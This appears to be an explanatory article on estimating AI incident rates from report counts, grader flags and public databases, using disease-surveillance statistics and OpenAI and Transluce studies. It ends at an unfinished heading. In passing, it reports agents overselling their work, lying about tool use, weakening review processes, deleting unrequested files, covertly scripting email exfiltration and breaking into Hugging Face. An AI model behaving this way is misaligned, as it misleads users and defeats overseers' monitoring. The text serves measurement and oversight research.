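# Updating AI incident rates from monitoring data: when to revise the rate and when to revise the reporting model

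## What a count of incident reports measures

AI incident monitoring records cases in which an AI system misbehaves or does harm, so that developers, regulators and the public can track whether such cases are becoming more common. An incident is an event that meets a written definition of harm or misbehaviour by an AI system, whether or not anyone notices it. A report is a record that a user, employee, journalist or outside body noticed an incident, or that a grader flagged one. A grader is a language model or classifier that labels whether a transcript contains an incident. Monitoring teams count reports, but most of them want to know how many incidents occurred.

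Suppose a developer's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a week. Over the past ten weeks, its staff have confirmed 200 reports of misbehaving agents, or 20 a week. An earlier audit found that one incident in four is reported, so the developer estimates that there are about 80 incidents a week, or 8 per 100,000 sessions. In week eleven, traffic is unchanged but 60 reports arrive. Several explanations fit this increase equally well, and a tripling of the incident rate is only one of them.

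The Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026 of AI systems acting outside their users' control, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds its cases in users' posts on X. Such posts are worth collecting because they describe real use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that laboratory evaluations of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) can demonstrate behaviour that may not occur outside the laboratory. But a monthly total of posts also depends on how many people use agents and on how many of those who see one misbehave post about it.

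### The identity

One line of arithmetic connects reports to incidents:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability + false reports

"Expected" means the average over many weeks like this one. For the developer's ordinary week, the sum is 1,000,000 × 8/100,000 × 1/4 + 0 = 20. The last term is zero because staff confirmed all 200 earlier reports.

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in sessions, messages or, for a self-driving car, miles. It grows when a developer opens a coding agent to free accounts. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as the share of sessions in which an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. A model update can raise or lower this rate overnight. The reporting probability is the share of incidents that become reports. Adding a "report a problem" button beside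 every answer will raise it. False reports describe incidents that did not happen, such as a user's complaint about a deletion she requested the day before and has forgotten.

True reports double to 40 if exposure doubles to 2,000,000 sessions, the incident rate doubles to 16 per 100,000, or the reporting probability doubles to one half. False reports are added to the true ones, so a rise from 5 to 10 false reports increases the total by only 5. Because the other terms multiply, moderate changes compound. With traffic fixed, raising the incident rate and the reporting probability by 73 per cent each turns 20 true reports into about 60.

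The reporting probability is usually the product of several smaller probabilities, so a change in any one of them changes the result. CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text on disease surveillance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, follows 100 people infected with *Shigella*, a bacterial disease of the gut. Of these, 76 have symptoms, 28 see a doctor, 9 give a sample for culture, 7 test positive and 6 end up in the official count. If doctors ordered a culture for all 28 patients, and the extra samples tested positive and were reported at the same rates as the first 9, the official count would rise from 6 to about 19 with no new infections. Similarly, an AI incident is counted only if the user notices that something went wrong, traces it to the agent, finds the form and sends it, and a reviewer accepts the report.

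*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use the same breakdown, treating a raw count as a mixture of exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to observe and report the harm. Abraham and colleagues' data on autonomous vehicles contain 565 media reports of 75 incidents, whereas the identity assumes that duplicates have been merged, so that each incident yields at most one report.

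The awkward property of the identity is that a count fixes only the product. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, set out the standard model in two steps. Nature draws a number of events with average λ, and then each event becomes a report with probability p. The resulting reports behave exactly like events with average λp. Many events with poor reporting and few events with good reporting therefore produce the same data, and "every event was reported" is always one of the solutions that fit. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) gives a proof for the simplest case, in which incidents arise at a constant rate and people report each one at a constant rate for as long as it lasts. (Duration matters in that model because a lasting incident has more chances of a report.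 A deleted folder stays missing for weeks, while a false sentence in a chat scrolls out of sight.)

Extra variables give limited help. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 data points, with one known variable driving the events and another driving the reporting, and ran the simulation 5,000 times for each setting. However strongly the reporting variable affected reporting, the estimates were too scattered to show whether it raised or lowered the reporting probability.

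So the reporting probability has to come from outside the series of counts. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), a paper on disease surveillance, makes the same point about time series, where models with different reporting probabilities fit almost identically. It also describes a simple correction, which is to multiply the count by the inverse of an assumed reporting probability. The developer's audit put that probability at one in four, so 20 reports a week become 80 incidents. If the true share were one in five, there would be 100. The same correction gives 60 × 4 = 240 incidents for week eleven, which is right only if the audit's one in four still holds.

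### What could have produced 60 reports

- Chance. Counts vary from week to week with nothing else changing. If incidents occur independently and the average is still 20, a week with 60 or more reports comes up less than once in a trillion weeks, so the example rules out ordinary luck. Clusters are another matter. One faulty prompt template that fifty users copy can fill a week by itself, and statisticians call the extra variation that clusters cause overdispersion.

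- More use. The example rules this out, since traffic stayed at 1,000,000 sessions. If the sessions have shifted towards riskier tasks, that belongs under the incident rate, because exposure here is a plain count of sessions.

- A higher incident rate. With reporting unchanged, 60 reports imply 240 incidents, or 24 per 100,000 sessions.

- More complete reporting. With 80 incidents as before, a reporting probability of three quarters gives 60. CDC's *Lesson 6* describes the equivalent in medicine, where a newly arrived doctor or infection-control nurse reports cases more consistently and the count rises with no change in the disease. A new grader can do the same. SecurityBrief New Zealand relates OpenAI's account of a monitor on its internal coding agents, which flagged every interaction that employees had reported and found further cases that they had not. There is a ceiling on this explanation: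 if all 80 incidents became reports, the average would be 80, so a week with 150 confirmed reports would need something more.

- More false reports. Staff checked the earlier 200, and whether all 60 would survive the same check is open until someone does it. In OpenAI's five months of monitoring, about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions raised a moderate-severity alert, and many of them came from the company's own staff testing the agents on purpose. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* likewise notes that some of the episodes under investigation in September 2026 were routine internal tests.

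- Late reports arriving together. NextGenU's *Step 2*, from a public-health course, describes laboratories that save up their results and send them in batches, so that a slump in the count precedes a jump. Delays in AI reporting can be long. Among the autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the mean was 170 days. A deliberate look back has a similar effect: Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* quotes OpenAI's commitment, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, to review past actions of its models over several months. Whatever that review finds will be new as a report and old as an incident. Sorting reports by the date of the event removes the illusion, provided that someone recorded the date.

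All six depend on the written definition of an incident. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This counts as an incident if the definition covers attempts, but not if it requires harm. A developer that switched from the narrower definition to the broader one in week eleven would see its count rise even if its agents behaved the same way.

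### A few statistical ideas

The Poisson distribution describes how a count varies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If reports average 20 a week, about 95 weeks in 100 will have between 12 and 29.

A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For 200 reports in ten weeks, the 95 per cent interval for the average number of reports per week is about 17 to 23.

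A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing has changed. For a week with 30 reports against an average of 20, it is about 0.02. People often misread this as a 2 per cent probability that nothing has changed.

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Those 30 reports are about 8.7 times more probable if the average has risen to 30 than if it is still 20.

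A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. If a reviewer gives the rise to 30 a prior of 10 per cent, and no change is the only alternative, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior is about 49 per cent.

The same rule applies to the 60 reports. The expected count is 60 whether the incident rate or the reporting probability has tripled, so the likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is exactly 1 and their posterior odds equal their prior odds. The count is still overwhelming evidence that something changed, but identifying what changed requires other evidence, such as the dates of the events or a random audit, meaning a careful check of randomly chosen sessions whether or not anybody reported them.

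### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the rate really has tripled, but the team attributes the rise to better reporting. An additional 160 incidents then occur during each week of delay, and at a reporting probability of one in four, 120 of them never reach the team. CDC gives a medical example. When nobody reports a food handler with hepatitis A, the health department misses its chance to give the restaurant's customers protective treatment, which could have prevented the outbreak that follows.

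The opposite mistake is to treat a reporting artefact as a real rise. Engineers then search for a fault that does not exist, or roll back a model that was no worse than its predecessor. NextGenU notes that false outbreaks in hospitals lead to needless antibiotics and tests. An AI developer also risks penalising whoever improved detection. If a team installs a better grader and then faces an emergency review and a bad quarterly chart, the next team has a reason to keep its old grader, and the developer ends up knowing less about its incidents.

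According to CDC, public health officials usually treat an apparent increase in cases as real until someone proves otherwise, because their first duty is to protect the public. A single case of some diseases, such as botulism, is often enough to start an investigation. This default suits severe AI incidents, where a week's delay may do serious harm. It is harder to defend for mild, frequent incidents. Even for severe ones, it is a better reason to respond promptly than to change the estimated rate permanently. A team can restrict a risky feature immediately and leave the rate at 8 per 100,000 until it has checked the reports.

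### Forecasting reports and forecasting incidents

The right estimate also depends on what somebody wants to predict. With the same traffic in week twelve, each explanation of the 60 gives a pair of forecasts:

| Explanation of week eleven | Expected reports in week twelve | Expected incidents in week twelve |
|---|---|---|
| The incident rate tripled and stays there | 60 | 240 |
| A new grader raised the reporting probability to 3/4 for good | 60 | 80 |
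| A news story raised it to 3/4 for one week | 20 | 80 |
| A lasting source adds 40 false reports a week | 60 | 80 |
| A backlog of 40 old reports arrived | 20 | 80 |

Staffing the review desk or forecasting how many entries a public database will hold by December requires the middle column, with every reporting change kept in the model. Forecasting harm requires the right-hand column, with those changes taken out. Reported and actual incidents can diverge for a long time. CDC recounts that during the 1981 toxic shock syndrome epidemic, reported cases fell further than actual cases once publicity had faded. Abraham and colleagues say their analysis of media-based records describes reporting patterns and not true incident rates, which makes it a better guide to future entries than to future harm.

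Harm can mean a total or a rate, and in a case study by Mengesha and colleagues the two moved in opposite directions. They estimate that US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the thoughts, or failed to discourage them, went from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the total rose by two thirds while the share fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of mostly press reports, went from 2 to 12. Someone forecasting entries would have been right to predict a steep rise, but it would probably have been wrong to infer from that rise that chatbots were behaving worse per conversation. This conclusion is uncertain because the estimates extrapolate OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT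 to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, the combination of growing use and a falling rate kept 58.6 per cent of the weight.

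## Estimating a rate from a developer's own traffic

A developer that keeps its users' sessions can estimate an incident rate without relying on incident reports. Its staff run a grader over a random sample of sessions, check some of them by hand, correct the grader's count for its errors, and give the result with an uncertainty interval. A small mistake at one of these steps can change the estimate more than a doubling of the true incident rate would.

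### Which sessions go into the sample

An estimate applies only to the kind of traffic it was sampled from. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, used the same graders on two collections of coding-agent sessions, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers called *SWE-chat* and Transluce's internal traffic. The graders looked for overselling, where an agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. They found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1 per cent of 3,627 internal ones. With milder cases included, the rates were 34.7 and 5.7 per cent. Counting every case instead of only the severe ones multiplies the public rate by 19, so the definition matters about as much as the population.

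The cause of the gap between the two groups is unclear, because their tasks, models and working habits may have differed. A few users can also dominate a sample. Transluce measured a second behaviour, monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review process without permission. One person's sessions supplied 41 of the severe cases in SWE-chat, almost half of the total, possibly because those sessions contained explicit review rules for an agent to break. An interval that treats those 41 cases as independent will be too narrow.

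Suppose half of a developer's sessions resemble SWE-chat and half resemble Transluce's. Severe overselling then occurs in 0.95 per cent of sessions. If the public-style share grows to three quarters, the rate rises to about 1.4 per cent, even though the agent's behaviour within each group is unchanged. The rise is real, but rolling back the model would not reverse it. A team can spot this by estimating a rate for each group, then weighting the rates by each group's share of traffic.

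### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true incidents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from both groups of sessions:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

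and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, with 8 incidents per 100,000 sessions, uses a grader with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. In 100,000 sessions, the grader flags 6.4 of the 8 incidents and about 100 of the 99,992 harmless sessions. Of these roughly 106 flags, 94 per cent are false. With enough decimal places, the formula still recovers the true rate, since (0.001064 − 0.001) / 0.799 is 0.00008, or 8 per 100,000.

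The specificity could fall to 99.8 per cent if users start asking agents to clear out old test data and the grader misclassifies these requested deletions as unrequested. The table compares this fall with a real doubling of the incident rate. Its last column gives the corrected rate the team would calculate if it still believed the specificity to be 99.9 per cent.

| Per 100,000 sessions | True flags | False flags | All flags | Corrected rate |
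|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 incidents, specificity 99.9% | 6.4 | 100 | 106 | 8 |
| 8 incidents, specificity 99.8% | 6.4 | 200 | 206 | 133 |
| 16 incidents, specificity 99.9% | 12.8 | 100 | 113 | 16 |

The drop in specificity nearly doubles the number of flags even if incidents don't change, while a true doubling of incidents adds only 6 per cent. If specificity instead improves to 99.95 per cent and nobody notices, the formula gives a negative rate, which Lee and colleagues would set to zero.

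*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines how the correction behaves when the labels used to measure the grader's errors do not match the traffic. The resulting error grows as the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, shrinks, so a weak grader can produce a badly wrong estimate. The developer's denominator is 0.799, which amplifies errors by only a quarter. But an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity, or 100 per 100,000, still becomes an error of 125 per 100,000 in the estimated rate. The true rate is 8 per 100,000, so a grader that is good by ordinary standards can still be useless for rare incidents. The same paper warns against using one set of labels to compare two models. If the grader makes more mistakes on one model's transcripts than on the other's, the shared correction creates a false difference between the models or hides a real one.

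OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures measure exposure to a risky situation, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly because the conversations are so uncommon. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

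OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is almost 20 times the developer's incident rate, so a change in the grader's false-positive rate would affect the number of flags much less. At 150 cases per 100,000, a grader with the developer's error rates would raise 120 true flags and 100 false ones. The slip in specificity to 99.8 per cent would then increase the flags by 45 per cent instead of nearly doubling them.

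### Checking by hand

Staff estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by labelling some sessions themselves and comparing their labels with the grader's. The uncertainty in those two estimates carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/h + r² × Se(1 − Se)/i] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged share among n graded sessions, r is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. Staff have labelled h harmless sessions and i incidents by hand.

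For common outcomes, a modest number of hand labels is enough. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a grader marks 30 per cent of answers correct, and about 200 hand labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The developer's task is harder because the outcome is rare. If it grades all 1,000,000 sessions from one week and its staff have labelled 10,000 harmless ones, uncertainty about the grader's specificity accounts for most of the variance, and the 95 per cent interval is 8 ± 78 per 100,000. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, the interval would be about 8 ± 8, because the number of false flags varies by chance.

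Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a pilot of about ten sessions with incidents and ten harmless ones to estimate the two error rates, then adding labels where they shorten the interval most. When incidents are rare, almost all of these extra labels should go to harmless sessions, because the sensitivity term is multiplied by the square of the incident rate and so adds little to the interval's width.

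#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small hand-labelled sample to correct a large machine-labelled one without estimating sensitivity or specificity at all. Staff label a random subsample, work out how far the grader overcounts in it, and subtract the overcount from the grader's result for the rest of the traffic:

estimate = flagged share in the large sample − average of (grader's label − staff's label) in the small sample

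Each label is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. Suppose staff label a random 100,000 of the week's sessions. This is far more than anyone would label in practice, but it keeps the numbers whole. The grader flagged 106 of these sessions and staff find 8 incidents, so the grader's overcount is 98 per 100,000. Among the other 900,000 sessions, the grader flagged 958, or 106.4 per 100,000. Subtracting the overcount gives an estimated incident rate of 106.4 − 98 = 8.4 per 100,000.

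The method saves labour when the grader and the staff mostly agree, because their disagreements then vary less across sessions than the incidents do. For a behaviour that occurs in 35 per cent of sessions, roughly the overall rate of overselling in SWE-chat, 500 hand labels alone give a 95 per cent interval of ± 4.2 percentage points. Adding a very large sample labelled by a grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity narrows the interval to ± 2.8 points, which would otherwise take more than 1,100 hand labels.

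At a rate of 8 per 100,000, this advantage disappears. With 100,000 hand labels, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2.8 per 100,000 if the team ignores the grader, 10.6 with prediction-powered inference and 13.3 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Both methods make the estimate less precise because nearly all of the grader's disagreements with staff are false flags, which far outnumber the incidents. PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.05, which reduces the variance by only 4 per cent compared with the hand labels alone.

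This ranking agrees with the theory. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also showed that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as any estimator can be under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the hand-labelled sessions are a random draw from the same traffic as the rest.

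Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the rate has changed since the hand labels were collected. Suppose the labels date from last quarter, when the rate was 8 per 100,000, and the rate has since doubled to 16 while the grader's error rates have stayed the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 16. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last quarter's overcount and gives 14.4. The lower variance is worth this small error, which fresh labels remove. Neither method is reliable with old labels if the grader's specificity has changed, so a team that watches for sudden rises needs new hand labels every period whichever formula it uses.

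#### Reading the flags

Most random sessions contain no incident, so it takes fewer hand labels to estimate the rate from flagged sessions. The developer's grader raises about 1,064 flags in a week of 1,000,000 sessions. If staff read a random 300 of them and confirm 18, or 6 per cent, then about 64 of the 1,064 flags are real. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 80 per cent gives 80 incidents, or 8 per 100,000 sessions, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 12. These 300 labels give a better estimate than 100,000 labels on random sessions if the team already knows the sensitivity. They also guard against a drop in specificity, because additional false flags would lower the share that staff confirm.

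The grader's sensitivity is harder to estimate. Staff need incidents found without the grader, such as those users reported. If the grader flags 40 of 50 such incidents, its estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent, with an interval of 67 to 89. However, users may be more likely to report obvious incidents, which a grader also catches more easily. The estimated sensitivity would then be too high and the estimated incident rate too low. Random audits avoid this bias, but 10,000 random sessions contain fewer than one incident on average.

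Hand labels can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that staff have resolved any disagreements. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases. For a behaviour that hard to define, estimates based on different reviewers' labels may differ by more than the width of any interval the formulas produce.

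### Intervals for rare events

At the developer's rate, someone who reads 10,000 random sessions has a 45 per cent chance of finding no incidents, so finding none does not mean that the rate is zero. By the rule of three, if N sessions contain no incidents, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. This is because the chance of seeing none at a rate r is close to e^(−rN), which falls to 5 per cent when rN is 3.

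For 10,000 clean sessions, the limit is 30 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate. Staff would need 37,500 clean sessions to lower the limit to 8 per 100,000. If a grader with 80 per cent sensitivity read the sessions instead, staff should divide the limit by 0.8 to allow for the incidents it missed. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for a sample of 100,000 conversations, where a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one event.

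A team that needs a single number can use the Jeffreys estimate, (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), where K is the number of incidents found and N is the number of sessions read. This is the mean of the posterior under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for an unknown proportion, and is equivalent to adding one session with half an incident to the data. For eight incidents in 100,000 sessions, the estimate is 8.5 per 100,000, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.8 to 15.1 from the same posterior.

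The estimate is never zero, so a team can always calculate how many times higher next month's rate is. When the team finds no incidents, though, the estimate mostly reflects the sample size. No incidents in 10,000 sessions gives an estimate of 5 per 100,000 sessions, and none in 1,000 gives 50. A chart that plots these estimates without their upper limits will show the rate falling whenever the team reads more sessions and still finds no incidents.

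### Forecasting a new model's rates

A new model may have different incident rates from the previous one, so developers want to estimate them before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) tested a way to do this with old traffic at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking then labelled the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the two sets of rates.

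The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, improved its simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before anyone inspected the outcomes. The study included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. It excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses.

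Williams and colleagues froze each grader's prompt before making the forecasts. This keeps the reporting model fixed, so a reworded prompt cannot explain a difference between forecast and outcome. They report the share of replies the graders flagged, but do not correct it for grader error to estimate an incident rate. Low shares do limit how often the graders could have flagged replies wrongly. For example, they flagged 3.7 GPT-5.4 replies per 100,000 for unsafe assistance with self-harm, so the specificity would be about 99.996 per cent even if every flag were false. A low share does not limit how many cases the graders could have missed.

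#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The simulation did well at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts evaluations, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on and cover only disallowed content. In that area, a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

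The simulation did less well against the simpler previous-rate baseline, which assumes that every category will stay at the last model's rate. The simulation came closer in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the observed counts were under each forecast, and common categories dominate it. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. But the simulation forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, and they rose to 322.

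An earlier version of this comparison looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20) because the team had miscopied the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. The comparison with Challenging Prompts on GPT-5.4's rates also weakened, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, when the team fixed an error in that baseline. The team made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the p = 0.047 result as confirmation.

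The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that many rates barely changed between models while the simulation had a fixed bias, which would hurt it most in the stable categories. That is plausible, but a forecaster does not know in advance which rates will change. The evidence supports using the simulation before release to look for large changes, while keeping the previous rate as a serious alternative for estimating the rate itself. The previous rate is also unstable, since the median variation from week to week within one deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, though updates to the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) may account for part of that variation.

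OpenAI also says that, in these experiments, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, but 37 per cent of such samples contain none. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has defined takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new types, this gave a detection threshold of 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would have given 0.4 per 100,000, but it assumes that the audit would notice a single odd reply, which is easy to overlook.

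#### The calculator-hacking miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. A monitoring team that used the forecast as its baseline would have seen an apparent twentyfold increase in the first weeks after release, although the rate had only about tripled from the previous model.

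Two things could have gone wrong. The simulated environment might have differed from the real one, or users might have sent GPT-5.4 different prompts from those they had sent GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 again on prompts from its own deployment:

- They compared that second simulation with GPT-5.4's real traffic. The model and the mix of prompts were the same, so any gap came from the simulated environment.
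- They compared it with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's prompts. The model and the environment were the same, so any gap came from the change in prompts.

The two errors multiply to give the total, and they can partly cancel if they point in opposite directions. The environment caused most of the error in the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking miss. The team suspects the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used for real traffic, and says it has since fixed this.

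The finding that prompts matter less applies to neighbouring models in one product. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders without access to OpenAI's traffic could use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. They found much larger errors in the six categories most connected to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Old chats contain few long tasks in which an agent could do these things.

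Agents are also harder to simulate, because what they do next depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the incidents that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees. A separate model then compared real endings with simulated ones, and at first it picked the simulated ending as the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those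 in the real sessions.

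## Estimating a rate from reports and public records

Regulators, journalists and outside researchers can't sample a developer's traffic, so they estimate incident rates from cases that somebody chose to report. In a random sample, every session has the same chance of selection, so the share of incidents in the sample estimates the share in the traffic. An incident's chance of being reported, however, depends on what happened, to whom and where.

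Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an AI failure and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, record it and disclose it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user passes easily, because a screenshot can go viral. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never pass, since no single applicant can see the pattern. If half of the incidents that reached each filter got through it, about 16 in every 1,000 would reach the database.

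Developers need such reports too, because automated monitors miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### How two public databases count

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit news articles and the occasional legal filing or social media post. Human editors decide whether each submission describes an incident and merge articles about the same event into one entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in 2026 and found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of them, so the habits of a small group can change the total. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in 2022 to limited data collection, not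 to fewer incidents.

That dip affects later comparisons. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that entries about malicious uses of AI have grown eightfold since 2022. Some of this growth may come from the low starting point.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) largely automates its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to an incident) or neither. The system matches articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later may become a second entry.

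Duplicates can make up most of the results of a narrow search. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm in the United States, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. These are too few cases to establish a trend, even though the number of matching entries rose almost tenfold.

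Merging requires deciding what to count. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. Booth cites an estimate that, after an update in December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images per hour. A database could record that episode as one entry, while a count of victims would run into the thousands.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index report, gives the latest annual figures, with 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and 233 for 2024. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in the database's count partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and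 that contributors submit only some of those.

The editors also backfill, adding old incidents as people submit them. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), the previous edition, already gave the figure of 233 for 2024. The 55 per cent rise therefore probably compares two early counts, each taken within months of the year's end, which is fairer than comparing an early count for 2025 with a 2024 total that includes an extra year of additions.

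### Dividing by exposure

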